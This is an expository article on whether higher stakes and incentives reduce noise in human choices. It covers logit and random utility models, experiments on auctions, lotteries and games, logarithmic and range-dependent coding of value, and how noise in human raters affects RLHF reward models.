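# Whether higher stakes and incentives make human choices less noisy

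## Choice noise and how experiments change the stakes

Choice noise is the variation in a person's choices when the options stay the same. For example, someone might accept a gamble on Monday and turn down the identical gamble on Thursday, having learned nothing in between. Experimenters have studied choice noise since at least 1951, when Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people the same bets. Economists still disagree over whether it shrinks when more money depends on the choice. The disagreement now matters outside economics too, because AI developers train their models on people's choices between pairs of responses.

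One such person is a rater, whose job is to compare two AI responses to the same request and say which is better. The rater picks response A, then picks it again three days later when the same pair comes up with the earlier answer hidden. Repeating the choice doesn't show that the rater feels strongly about the difference, or even that they read both responses with care. A rater who always picks the longer response will repeat every choice without caring about the matter or reading to the end, and someone tossing a coin will repeat about half of them.

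*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes such a test, in which ten participants who had compared chatbot responses to their own queries judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). Consistency (how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again) was therefore higher where people reported a stronger preference, though with samples this small the gap could be due to chance.

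The link between careful work and consistent choices is not simple either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters read the responses they were comparing. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, but going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Both habits take effort, though going back and forth looks more like indecision. Agreement between raters is also different from consistency in one rater's own choices.

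### From comparisons to a formula

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works. Raters compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by learning to predict the raters' choices. The developers then tune the language model towards responses that score highly, so noise in the comparisons can reach the finished model. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

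To learn scores from choices, one needs a rule that connects them. Suppose that a rater values response A at uA and response B at uB, and that at the moment of choice a random error adds itself to each value. The rater picks whichever total is larger. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) gives this general idea its usual name, additive random utility. If the errors follow one convenient distribution (the extreme-value distribution, for those who want to look it up), the chance of choosing A is

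P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/s))

This is the logit formula, also called the Bradley–Terry model in work on paired comparisons. The utility difference, uA − uB, is how much more the chooser values option A than option B. The size of the noise is s, and 1/s is the precision parameter, often written lambda. When s is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss, and as s approaches zero, the chooser almost always takes the option they value more.

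When the utility difference and the noise s are both 1, the chance of choosing A is 73%. Halving the noise raises it to 88%, and so does doubling the utility difference. Only the ratio of the two matters, so the formula cannot separate how much a rater cares from how carefully the rater chooses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the standard version for reward models, which leaves out s. This in effect fixes s at 1, so the noise affects the scores instead, and an erratic rater and a nearly indifferent one both produce small score differences.

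The formula also predicts how often repeated choices match. If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8 this is 0.68, which is the match rate for the ten participants. By this calculation, they behaved like people who pick their favoured response four times in five, with a utility difference about 1.4 times the size of the noise. The ratio would be about 1.7 for the "much better" pairs and about 0.9 for the "slightly better" pairs. These figures are illustrative, since real pairs differ from one another and a rater may remember an earlier answer.

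Some of the error could come from circumstances, such as the choice made just before. Sanborn and Spicer tested this in two experiments with risky choices by controlling the order of the trials. Order had no effect on consistency, which suggests that the noise comes from inside the chooser. But the random-utility reading has limits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defensibly train on that preference. They worry, however, that a rater who has no preference, or whose choices follow surface wording or the order of presentation, can look the same in the data.

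### Four measures that go by the name of noise

Studies of incentives use "noise" for at least four quantities, and higher stakes can move one of them while the rest stay put.

The measure closest to the definition is how often people change their choice when they see the same pair twice. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants made 50 paid choices, of which 10 were repeats. If the options stay on the same sides of the screen, someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had raters judge how similar two responses were, reversed the order of the responses for the second showing and left a substantial delay before it.

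Many experiments ask each person only once, so they can report only dispersion, the spread of answers across people, which mixes noise with real differences between them. In *The Impact of Incentive Payments on Outcomes for Common Experimental Methods*, a review for the US Department of Agriculture, Rosch, Fooks and colleagues (2019) use an imaginary race to show how pay can affect dispersion. Five hundred people run 100 metres, then run it again for a prize that goes to anyone who finishes within 30 seconds. The slow runners speed up, but the fast ones have little room to improve, so the times bunch together. This can happen even if no runner's times become steadier from one race to the next.

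The same can happen with choices. If Ana picks gamble A nine times in ten and Ben picks it one time in ten, their combined choices are split evenly, which is the most dispersed that choices between two options can be. Suppose the experimenter then raises the stakes, and Ben reconsiders and starts picking A nine times in ten too. Dispersion drops sharply, because 90% of all choices now go to A, but Ana and Ben each still repeat a choice 82% of the time.

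A group's choices can also stay stable while its members change theirs. In the data that *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses, 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. The share choosing each lottery stayed much the same, but in more than half of the pairs, over 30% of the people changed their answer. Noise like this can mislead researchers about whether preferences are stable. Economists had long found that more people choose the safer of two gambles than their own stated valuations would imply, and had taken this as a sign that preferences are unstable. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) found that stable preferences could account for 80–90% of the experiments they examined, once they allowed for noise and for differences between people.

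When a task has a right answer, or a theory predicts one, researchers often measure how far people's answers are from it. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 31 studies and found that rewards reduced the variance of the data around the predicted outcome in virtually all of them. Economists often cite this result as a reason to pay participants, but it does not by itself show that pay makes choices more consistent. The average squared distance from a right answer is the variance of the answers around their own mean plus the square of the systematic error (error in the same direction each time). Pay could reduce either part, and the variance itself may include differences between people.

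The remaining measure is the precision parameter, which researchers estimate by fitting the logit formula or a related one to many choices at once. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), who made thinking time costly in a lottery experiment, both counted inconsistent choices and estimated a decision-error parameter together with risk aversion. Estimating a parameter requires no repeated pairs, but it depends on assumptions. If a person's tastes do not fit the researcher's chosen utility function, the misfit shows up as noise. So do lapses, which are choices made at random through a slip or inattention. O'Donoghue and colleagues, who use a structural model of this general type, warn that a test based on such a model may reject stable preferences because its assumptions about noise are wrong.

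People can choose consistently and still be wrong. A bidder who offers $12 every time for something worth $10 to them has no choice noise but is always wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be very consistent on repeated items while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model scored sections of research papers more reproducibly than human annotators did, but cautioned that a model can reproduce the same bias on every run.

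### Ways to change the stakes

Stakes are how much a person gains or loses depending on what they choose. The simplest experiment compares a hypothetical choice, which the person knows has no real consequences, with a real one. *Risk as Challenge* (2019) quotes a 1989 finding by the economist Colin Camerer that playing a gamble for real did not make people's choices more reliable. Real payment can still shift the average answer in one direction, but such a shift isn't direct evidence about noise. For example, according to Rosch and colleagues, people nearly always say they would pay more when the question is hypothetical.

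Another approach is to multiply the payoffs. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, scaled the payoffs in an auction by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, with possible earnings of up to $250. Bidders kept bidding above the level that theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders, but the scatter of their bids fell significantly. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, describe a game in which the pot grows until one of three players ends it, played for a maximum of either $25.60 or $2,560. With the smaller sums, 2.6% of games ended at the first opportunity, compared with 72% over the last fifteen rounds with the larger sums. This difference is poor evidence on choice noise because each player was also reacting to what the others might do.

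Multiplying the stakes and moving from hypothetical to paid choices are different kinds of change. Rosch and colleagues cite an earlier review of 74 studies, which found that going from no incentive to a low one had a greater effect than going from low to high.

Experimenters on a budget often reduce the chance that a choice counts for payment. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) paid a random 10% of participants according to their choices. Other experiments pay everyone, but for one decision drawn from many. A one-in-twenty chance of $100 has the same expected value as a certain $5, but people don't always treat the two alike. *Leaving Money on the Table* (Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2025) offered 1,116 survey respondents these two options, and 57% took the lottery while 25% took the certain sum. Paying for a randomly drawn choice can also alter the choices under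 study. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) tested whether people value a two-stage gamble the same as a one-stage gamble with the same odds. People who made a single choice for money did, but violations appeared among people who made many choices and were paid for one.

Finally, an experimenter can change who bears the outcome. In the dictator game, one participant divides a sum of money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The sum can be large while the chooser's own share is small or zero. Raters are often in a similar position, since the people who later use the model bear most of the consequences.

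### When a payment works as an incentive

Paying people does not by itself give them a stake in their choices. In a 1982 paper, the economist Vernon Smith set out conditions for experimental incentives, two of which are relevant to choice noise.

Pay must depend on the choice, a condition economists call salience. *Vernon's Precepts*, a set of course slides by Healy, contrasts money earned by winning an auction, which is salient, with a fee for showing up, which is not. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) found that economists generally make pay depend on participants' choices, while psychologists usually pay a flat fee or give course credit. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour whichever response they preferred. By Smith's standard, this compensated them for their time but gave them no monetary reason to choose one response over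 the other.

The pay must also outweigh the chooser's other motives, a condition economists call dominance. The motive that matters most for noise is avoiding effort. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) treats what a participant values as a function of both money and the effort of getting it, which includes thinking and calculating as well as acting. If the better of two options is worth ten cents more, but finding it takes five minutes of arithmetic, most people would guess even though the pay is salient. Smith's remedy was to make rewards large relative to the complexity of the task, and in his market experiments he paid traders a five-cent commission on each exchange to compensate them for the effort.

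Dominance can fail even when the payment looks reasonable. The remaining 18% of the respondents whom Alston and colleagues surveyed declined any payment. About a quarter of those who received a gift card had not redeemed it nine months later, including 9 of the 36 who had won $100. Most of the respondents were academics, for whom $5 may be too little to bother redeeming, so one should not expect the same rate among people who rate responses for a living. But an experimenter who assumed that money motivated all 1,116 respondents would have been wrong about many of them.

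Some errors persist even when an experiment meets both conditions. Cox and Sadiraj point out that larger payoffs may help a lazy or distracted participant understand the task, but may do nothing for one who has misunderstood it without realizing. That person has no reason to look again and will make the same mistake consistently, whatever the payoff. When the task is to report a preference, Gneezy observes in *Experimental methods*, there is no agreed "better" answer for the incentive to reward. Pay can at most encourage people to work out what they want and report it truthfully.

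## If noise has a fixed size, larger payoffs should drown it out

Higher stakes could make choices more consistent even if the chooser doesn't think any harder. Suppose a person's valuations are stable and the random error in the logit formula keeps the same typical size however much the options are worth. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by four and utility rises in proportion, the utility difference between the options also becomes four times as large while the noise stays the same, so the person picks the better option more often.

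Woodford (2025) explains in lecture slides that Mosteller and Nogee assumed people's valuations are stable when they treated two gambles as equally valuable to someone who chose each half the time. A further assumption is that noise has a fixed size, and experimenters can test this by changing the payoffs.

In the earlier example, where the utility difference and the noise level are both 1, quadrupling the payoffs raises the chance of choosing the better option from 73% to 98%, and the chance of making the same choice on a repeat from 61% to 96%. The table shows how the improvement depends on the initial utility difference when the noise level is 1.

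| Utility difference at first | Chooses better option | Repeats the choice | Chooses better option, payoffs × 4 | Repeats the choice, payoffs × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 98% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Someone who barely distinguishes two options will still choose almost at random after the payoffs quadruple, and someone who finds the choice easy has little room to improve. An experimenter who used only nearly equal options could therefore raise the stakes, see almost no gain in consistency, and wrongly conclude that the noise had grown.

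### Lapses and curved utility

Lapses limit the improvement. Suppose the same person clicks at random in one choice out of ten, whatever the payoffs. Half of the random clicks still land on the better option, so even enormous payoffs cannot raise the share of better choices above 95%, or the match rate on repeats above 90.5%. In the middle row of the table, quadrupling the payoffs would raise the match rate from 59% to 88%, compared with 61% to 96% without lapses.

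Lapses can mislead a researcher who fits the plain logit formula, which has no term for them. The formula predicts almost no mistakes at high stakes, so it can fit the random clicks only with a lower precision parameter. The researcher would then report that noise grew with the payoffs, even though the person lapsed at the same rate as before.

Utility may also rise more slowly than money. Economists often write the utility of a payoff x as x^(1−r), where r measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal. A person with r = 0 values the second $10 as much as the first, and a person with a higher r is more cautious about gambles. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) estimated r between 0.42 and 0.44 in three sets of experimental games. At r = 0.43, multiplying the money by four multiplies utility by only 2.2. The person in the middle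 row would then choose the better option 90% of the time and make the same choice when asked again 82% of the time.

With still more curvature, the effect of stakes disappears. At r = 1, utility is the logarithm of the payoff, so multiplying both payoffs by four doesn't change the difference in utility. Above 1, larger payoffs would make choices noisier. A researcher who picks r after seeing the data can therefore reconcile fixed noise with almost any effect of stakes, so independent evidence on r helps. Goeree and colleagues had some, because the people who played one of their games also chose between lotteries. Those choices gave an r of 0.31, a little lower than the games gave but well above zero.

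### When mistakes cost almost nothing

If noise has a fixed size, people should make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The economist Glenn Harrison criticised a good deal of laboratory evidence on the grounds that mistakes cost the subjects little. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Experimenters had found that people bid more than they would if they cared only about their average winnings, and had therefore rejected the simple theory of bidding. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989), Harrison argued that it was more natural to measure the expected payoff that bidders gave up than the distance between their bids and the predicted ones. By that measure, he concluded, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models.

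The two measures can be very different. Suppose four people bid for an object, each with a private value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. If the other three bid three quarters of their values, as the theory predicts, a bidder with a value of $8 does best to bid $6, for an expected profit of $1.02. Bidding $6.50 raises the chance of winning from 51% to 65% but cuts the profit from winning from $2 to $1.50, so the expected profit falls by only about 5 cents. Bidding $7 instead of $6 lowers it by about 21 cents. Near the best bid, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, which is why economists call such payoffs flat.

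Harrison later applied the argument to preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher selling price on the gamble they rejected. In the usual experiment, the experimenter draws a random buying price, and the participant sells the gamble if the offer is above their stated price. Stating the wrong price matters only when the offer falls between the stated price and the true one. With offers of up to $9.99, a participant who misstates their price by 45 cents loses about one cent on average, and an error of a dollar loses them about five cents.

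Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, ran this experiment with 14 students and paid them for one of their 18 decisions. They reversed their preferences 45% of the time, but each inconsistent decision cost them an average of only 0.6 cents. Another 20 students, who received a fixed payment, reversed theirs 49% of the time. Harrison then changed the gambles so that the two in each pair differed in expected value by $1 instead of 1 to 8 cents. The 25 students who faced the new pairs reversed their preferences 10% of the time.

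The fall from 45% to 10% fits the idea that noise stays fixed as utility differences grow, though the samples are small. It is weaker evidence about the effect of stakes themselves, because Harrison widened the gap between the gambles in each pair, mostly by raising the prize in one of them. This makes the better gamble easier to recognise as well as more profitable to choose. With a gap of only 10 cents, the reversal rate was slightly higher than in the original experiment.

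Cox, Smith and Walker, whose auctions Harrison had criticised, replied in a 1992 comment with the same title as his article, *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*. They objected that he had reported only median losses. A middling bid has little chance of winning, so changing it costs little, and the median hides the large losses of the few bidders who had a real chance of winning. They quote the economist Daniel Friedman, who pointed out that the losses would look negligible under Harrison's method even if four or more people bid at random. In one series of their auctions, participants earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, but would have earned $48.42 if they had bid to maximise their average winnings.

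Cox and colleagues had also tried making the flat payoffs steeper by tripling them, but this had no significant effect on the bids. When Smith and Walker used much larger multiples, the bids became less scattered but stayed too high. So flat payoffs may help explain why bids are scattered, but they do not seem to explain why people overbid on average.

Errors that lean in one direction can still come from noise if they lose less money than errors in the other direction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested this with two versions of an auction, one of which made overbidding less costly. People overbid in both, but more often where it cost less. Harrison was therefore right that the cost of an error affects how often people make it. But Goeree and colleagues needed risk aversion as well as noise in the model they fitted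 to the bids.

### What noise costs in lottery choices

Students bidding for a few dollars may not be typical. Alekseev (2018), in *Essays in Behavioral Labor and Welfare Economics*, estimated the cost of noise with a broader sample and larger sums. In a chapter written with Harrison, Morten Lau and Don Ross, he analysed the choices of 218 Danish adults between 60 pairs of lotteries, one of which the experimenters played out for money. The lotteries' expected value averaged 1,297 kroner, or about $195.

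For each person, the researchers fitted a curved utility function and a noise level to the 60 choices. They used the curve to convert each lottery into the certain sum the person would value equally. Under the fitted models, people had on average only a 62% chance of choosing the lottery they valued more. The researchers calculated that to count 90% of choices as good enough, one would have to overlook a loss of about 42 kroner ($6), or on average 78% of the gap in value between the two lotteries.

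Alekseev describes these costs as small in everyday terms but substantial relative to the stakes. The lotteries were worth about $195, but the two in a pair differed in value to the person choosing by only $14 on average. Since just one choice in 60 counted, choosing well was worth about 23 cents per decision. A study can therefore offer large prizes and still give people little reason to choose carefully. The 62% figure also depends on how well the fitted curve captures people's tastes.

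### Four times the money

Harrison and Alekseev examined how much errors cost at the payoffs people faced. A more direct test is to multiply the payoffs and change nothing else. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) did this for a set of two-player games in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*.

In Game A, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 90 cents if the choices are Up and Left, and 10 cents if they are Down and Right. Otherwise Column wins 10 cents. The loser gets nothing. Each player therefore wants to be hard to predict. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Right 90% of the time. Row then has no reason to favour Up or Down, because each earns 9 cents on average (a tenth of 90 for Up, nine tenths of 10 for Down).

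Game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, and Game C multiplies Row's by four as well. Neither change affects the Nash equilibrium, because each player's payoffs stay in the same proportion to each other. But the changes should matter if players are noisy. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by the logit formula, using each option's expected payoff as its utility. Those expected payoffs depend on how often the other player makes each choice, so in equilibrium each player's choice probabilities are the logit response to the other's. The larger the payoffs are relative to the noise, the closer play should come to the Nash equilibrium.

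Groups of 12 people at Caltech played the games for 50 rounds each, with randomly matched opponents. The percentages below are averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues list in their reanalysis of the experiment.

| Game | Row can win | Column can win | Row chose Up | Column chose Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢ or 10¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 77% |
| B | 90¢ or 10¢ | 40¢ | 63% | 76% |
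| C | $3.60 or 40¢ | 40¢ | 59% | 75% |
| Nash equilibrium, all three | | | 50% | 90% |

Choices barely changed with payoff size. McKelvey and colleagues tested four predictions about its effect, and none of the effects was statistically significant. Choices differed more between groups playing the same game than between games. In Game B, the share of Up choices ranged from 57% in one group to 69% in another.

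Row's incentives, by contrast, changed a lot. Given Column players' actual choices, Up earned Row about 20 cents a round in Game A and Down about 8. In Game C, Up earned about 92 cents and Down about 30. The advantage of playing Up grew from 13 cents to 62 cents, but Row players chose Up less often, 59% of the time instead of 64%. If the noise were fixed and Row players cared only about average winnings, they would have chosen Up about 95% of the time in Game C.

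A second way to compare the games is to estimate the precision parameter in each. McKelvey and colleagues obtained 5.38 for Game A and 1.97 for Game C, with an interval of 1.58 to 2.63 for Game C. If the noise were fixed in money terms, precision would have stayed at 5.38. If the noise had grown in proportion to the payoffs, precision would have fallen to a quarter of that, about 1.35. The Game C estimate lies between these two values, closer to the second. Taken at face value, it means the noise grew to about 2.7 times its size when the payoffs quadrupled.

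That would fit noise that grows with the payoffs, but more slowly. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) give another reason to doubt that noise is constant. Their paper, *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found that noise in a large experimental dataset responds to the costs and benefits of effort.

But the precision estimates come from a model that fits the games badly. If payoffs are in units of ten cents, solving the equilibrium equations for Game A with a precision of 5.38 gives 69% Up and 89% Right, while people chose Up 64% of the time and Right 77% of the time. In Game C, the fitted model again gives 89% Right, but people chose it 75% of the time. With errors this large, the precision estimates may partly reflect something other than noise.

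McKelvey and colleagues suspected that people differed, and their model fitted the data significantly better when they allowed players to differ. Goeree and colleagues preferred curved utility as an explanation. Up wins rarely but pays a lot, while Down wins often and pays little, so a cautious player has a reason to choose Down even without noise. With r = 0.43, the two options in Game A were within 3% of each other in expected utility, given how Column players behaved. With this r and one noise level for all the games, Goeree and colleagues predicted almost no change between Games B and C, which is close to what happened.

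This only partly defends fixed noise, because the comparison between B and C is an easy test. Even without curvature, a fixed precision of 5.38 predicts that people will choose Up about 55% of the time in both games. The step from A to B is a harder test. The same calculation predicts that choices of Up will fall from 69% to 55%, but they fell by about one percentage point.

Comparing precision across experiments would not settle the question either. Goeree and colleagues found that their noise estimates varied fifteenfold between three sets of games, while r hardly varied. They suspected that the noise estimates varied because the games differed in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Precision also depends on the unit used to measure payoffs, so the same behaviour gives an estimate ten times as large when the researcher counts in dollars instead of ten-cent units.

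Noise in one person's choices is hard to measure with games like matching pennies. In the Nash equilibrium, each player's options are worth the same, and quadrupling the payoffs leaves them equal. Players also have good reason to vary their choices on purpose, since an opponent can exploit anyone who always plays Up. Switching back and forth may therefore be good play, whereas in an ordinary choice between two gambles, or two AI responses, it suggests noise. The experiment does show that a group's choices can stay almost the same when the money quadruples, but it can't show whether each player became more or less likely to repeat a choice they had no reason to vary.

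## If noise grows with the payoffs, larger payoffs change little

People can easily tell a 5-pound weight from a 10-pound one but struggle to tell 100 pounds from 105, although both pairs differ by 5 pounds. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people can reliably notice grows roughly in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Gustav Fechner explained the law in the nineteenth century by proposing that sensation rises with the logarithm of the physical quantity. If people perceive the value of their options in a similar way, noise grows in proportion to the payoffs, and multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves choices as variable as before.

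For the person in the earlier example, quadrupling the payoffs with fixed noise raised the share of better choices from 73% to 98% and the match rate from 61% to 96%. If noise grows in proportion to the payoffs, the utility difference and the noise both rise from 1 to 4, so the figures stay at 73% and 61%. If noise grew only 2.7 times, as McKelvey and colleagues' estimates suggest, the person would choose the better option 81% of the time and the match rate would be 70%.

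A simple way to write proportional noise is to keep the logit formula but put in the logarithm of each option's value:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(log vA − log vB)))

The difference between the logarithms of the values vA and vB is the logarithm of their ratio, so only the ratio matters. Under this formula, an option worth 20 is chosen over one worth 16 as often as an option worth 5 is chosen over one worth 4. Economists have used the formula for choices between gambles, including Charles Holt and Susan Laury in their 2002 study of attitudes to risk, as Wilcox (2008) notes in *Stochastically more risk averse*.

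### Logarithmic coding of money

Weber's law may apply to money even though people read a sum like $40 and don't have to sense how large it is. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, argue that the brain holds an approximate sense of a number's size alongside the exact symbol. They cite a 2002 experiment in which people estimated product prices. The spread of the estimates grew in proportion to their average, as it does when people guess the number of dots on a screen.

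In their model, a sum of money X leaves a mental trace, which is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean log X and standard deviation ν. The person has to choose using the traces. When the choice is between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p, the chance of taking the gamble is

P(gamble) = Φ( (log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)) / (√2 ν) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the person trusts the trace over their prior expectations about the sums on offer. X and C appear only as a ratio, so multiplying both by the same number changes nothing. Khaw and colleagues fitted the model to one of Mosteller and Nogee's participants, with ν at 0.07. With those parameters, the person would pay 5 cents for an even chance of 12 cents about nine times in ten, and would pay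 $5 for an even chance of $12 equally often.

To test this, they gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of one to four times as much. The researchers chose awkward numbers to discourage students from working out the answer by arithmetic. Each choice came up several times, in random order. When the researchers plotted how often students gambled against the ratio X/C, the curves for the six sure amounts almost coincided. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve explained the choices better than six separate curves, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The main exception was the $31.40 curve, which was somewhat flatter, meaning choices were noisier at the highest stakes. That curve is also less certain, because fewer students faced that amount.

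Fixed noise combined with logarithmic utility, which the previous section showed can also make stakes irrelevant, doesn't explain the students' choices. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a person with this utility would never accept a 42% chance of getting nothing, and the students often did. Khaw and colleagues also fitted models with fixed noise and less sharply curved utility, but logarithmic coding fitted better.

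They intend the model for choices that people make by rough judgment, not for every choice about money. Someone offered a sure $20 or a sure $22 can compare the numbers exactly, so a noisy sense of the amounts wouldn't lead them to pick the $20. The largest sure amount was less than six times the smallest, and the pattern may not hold over a wider range. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious when real gambles grew to hundreds of dollars. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people what they would pay for a lottery and found that attitudes to risk changed systematically with the size of the stakes. Both results concern which option people favour, which can change even if noise doesn't, but they show that multiplying the payoffs can change behaviour.

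### Noise that depends on the range on offer

People may also judge a sum against the other sums they have come across. Woodford's (2022) lecture slides, *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, describe an experiment by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin in which people had to say quickly whether a number was above or below 65. They made more mistakes on numbers close to 65 when the experiment drew its numbers from a wider range. Choices between lotteries also became noisier when the payoffs varied more widely from one choice to the next.

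Woodford's explanation is that the brain has a limited capacity to represent different amounts, so a wider range of amounts has to fit into the same set of internal states. Recordings from monkeys show how this could work. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fire faster when a monkey is offered more juice. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa found that a given amount of juice produced less firing in sessions where the amounts varied more. Two drops and four drops therefore produce more similar signals when the most on offer is ten drops than when it is four, and the monkey should confuse them more often. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) also reports that these cells adapt to the range of values available.

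Neuroscientists call this kind of rescaling normalization. Another version, divisive normalization, divides the signal for each option by a total that includes the other options, so signals for two valuable options end up closer together. In *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018) found that adapting to recent values changed how random people's choices were, and they used a model of this type to explain it. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) concluded that divisive normalization doesn't give a good account of the values people learn from rewards. The evidence that context affects choice noise is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one formula.

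Wilcox's contextual utility is a range model for choices between gambles. He took the idea from experiments of the 1950s in which people confused the same tones more often when the tones in the experiment covered a wider range. In his model, each pair of gambles sets its own range, from the worst outcome in the pair to the best:

P(S over T) = F( λ (V(S) − V(T)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) )

V is the value of a gamble, u is the utility of a single outcome, and F is a function, such as the logit, that turns its input into a probability. For example, suppose someone who cares only about average winnings chooses between a sure $20 and an even chance of $50 or nothing. The gamble is worth $5 more on average and the outcomes span $50, so the input to F is a tenth of λ. If the payoffs quadruple, the difference becomes $20 and the span becomes $200, so the input and the choice probability stay the same.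 When Wilcox fitted several models to a well-known set of lottery choices, those with contextual utility predicted the choices better than those with fixed noise.

Noise could depend on the range of payoffs within a pair or within a whole session. If it depends on the session's range, quadrupling every payoff in the session leaves choices as noisy as before. With that same kind of noise, if an experimenter mixes small and quadrupled pairs in one session, all the pairs share the same noise, so people will choose more consistently in the larger pairs, and noise will look fixed to anyone who compares pairs within that session. Khaw and colleagues did mix small and large amounts, and the students' choices still depended almost entirely on the ratio. This fits logarithmic coding or Wilcox's pair-by-pair range better than a range set by the whole session.

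### Multiplying payoffs and adding to them

An experimenter can raise the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs or by adding the same amount to each. Multiplying widens the gap between the options, but adding doesn't change it. The table shows how each method affects a choice between options worth 5 and 4 for a person who initially chooses the better one 73% of the time. In the last row, the change applies to every option in the session.

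| How noise behaves | 5 against 4 | Multiplied by 4: 20 against 16 | 12 added: 17 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| Proportional to the options' values | 73% | 73% | 57% |
| Proportional to the session's range | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Adding the same amount to both payoffs can therefore distinguish between two explanations that make the same prediction about multiplying them. It is also relevant to how much is at stake in everyday decisions. Two jobs may both be very valuable, but if they are almost equally good, the stakes of choosing between them are low because the chooser loses little by picking the worse one.

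### High-value choices with the same gap

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, tested whether people choose less accurately between better options when the gap stays the same. They ran three experiments, with 270 choices per person:

- In the food task, 44 people rated 144 snacks from 0 to 10 and then chose between pairs of snacks.
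- In the art task, 50 people did the same with 107 abstract images.
- In the colour task, 70 people learned that each of 12 colours was worth between 1 and 12 points, and then chose between blocks of six coloured squares for money.

In the food and art tasks, both options came from the same third of the person's rating scale, and the researchers controlled statistically for the difference in ratings. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the person's earlier ratings. Ratings are noisy, and people may use the top of a scale differently from the bottom, so the colour task used points instead.

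For the colour task, the researchers took medium-value pairs of blocks and either added 4 points to every square or subtracted 4. A pair worth 33 and 42 points became a high-value pair worth 57 and 66, or a low-value pair worth 9 and 18. The gap is always 9 points, but the better block is worth twice as much as the other in the low-value pair and only 16% more in the high-value pair. If noise were proportional to the average value of the pair, someone who got the low-value choice right 95% of the time would get the high-value choice right only 66% of the time.

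Accuracy did not fall like this. In all three tasks, people chose faster and more accurately between high-value options than between medium-value ones, though the accuracy difference in the colour task was not statistically significant (P = 0.097). Across all three value levels, accuracy rose significantly with value in the art and colour tasks but not in the food task.

People chose faster as well as more accurately when the options were more valuable, so they didn't become more accurate by taking longer. The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. A higher threshold makes choices slower and more accurate, while evidence that builds up faster makes them quicker and more accurate. In the fitted model, evidence built up faster for the more valuable options in five of the six comparisons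 between neighbouring value levels.

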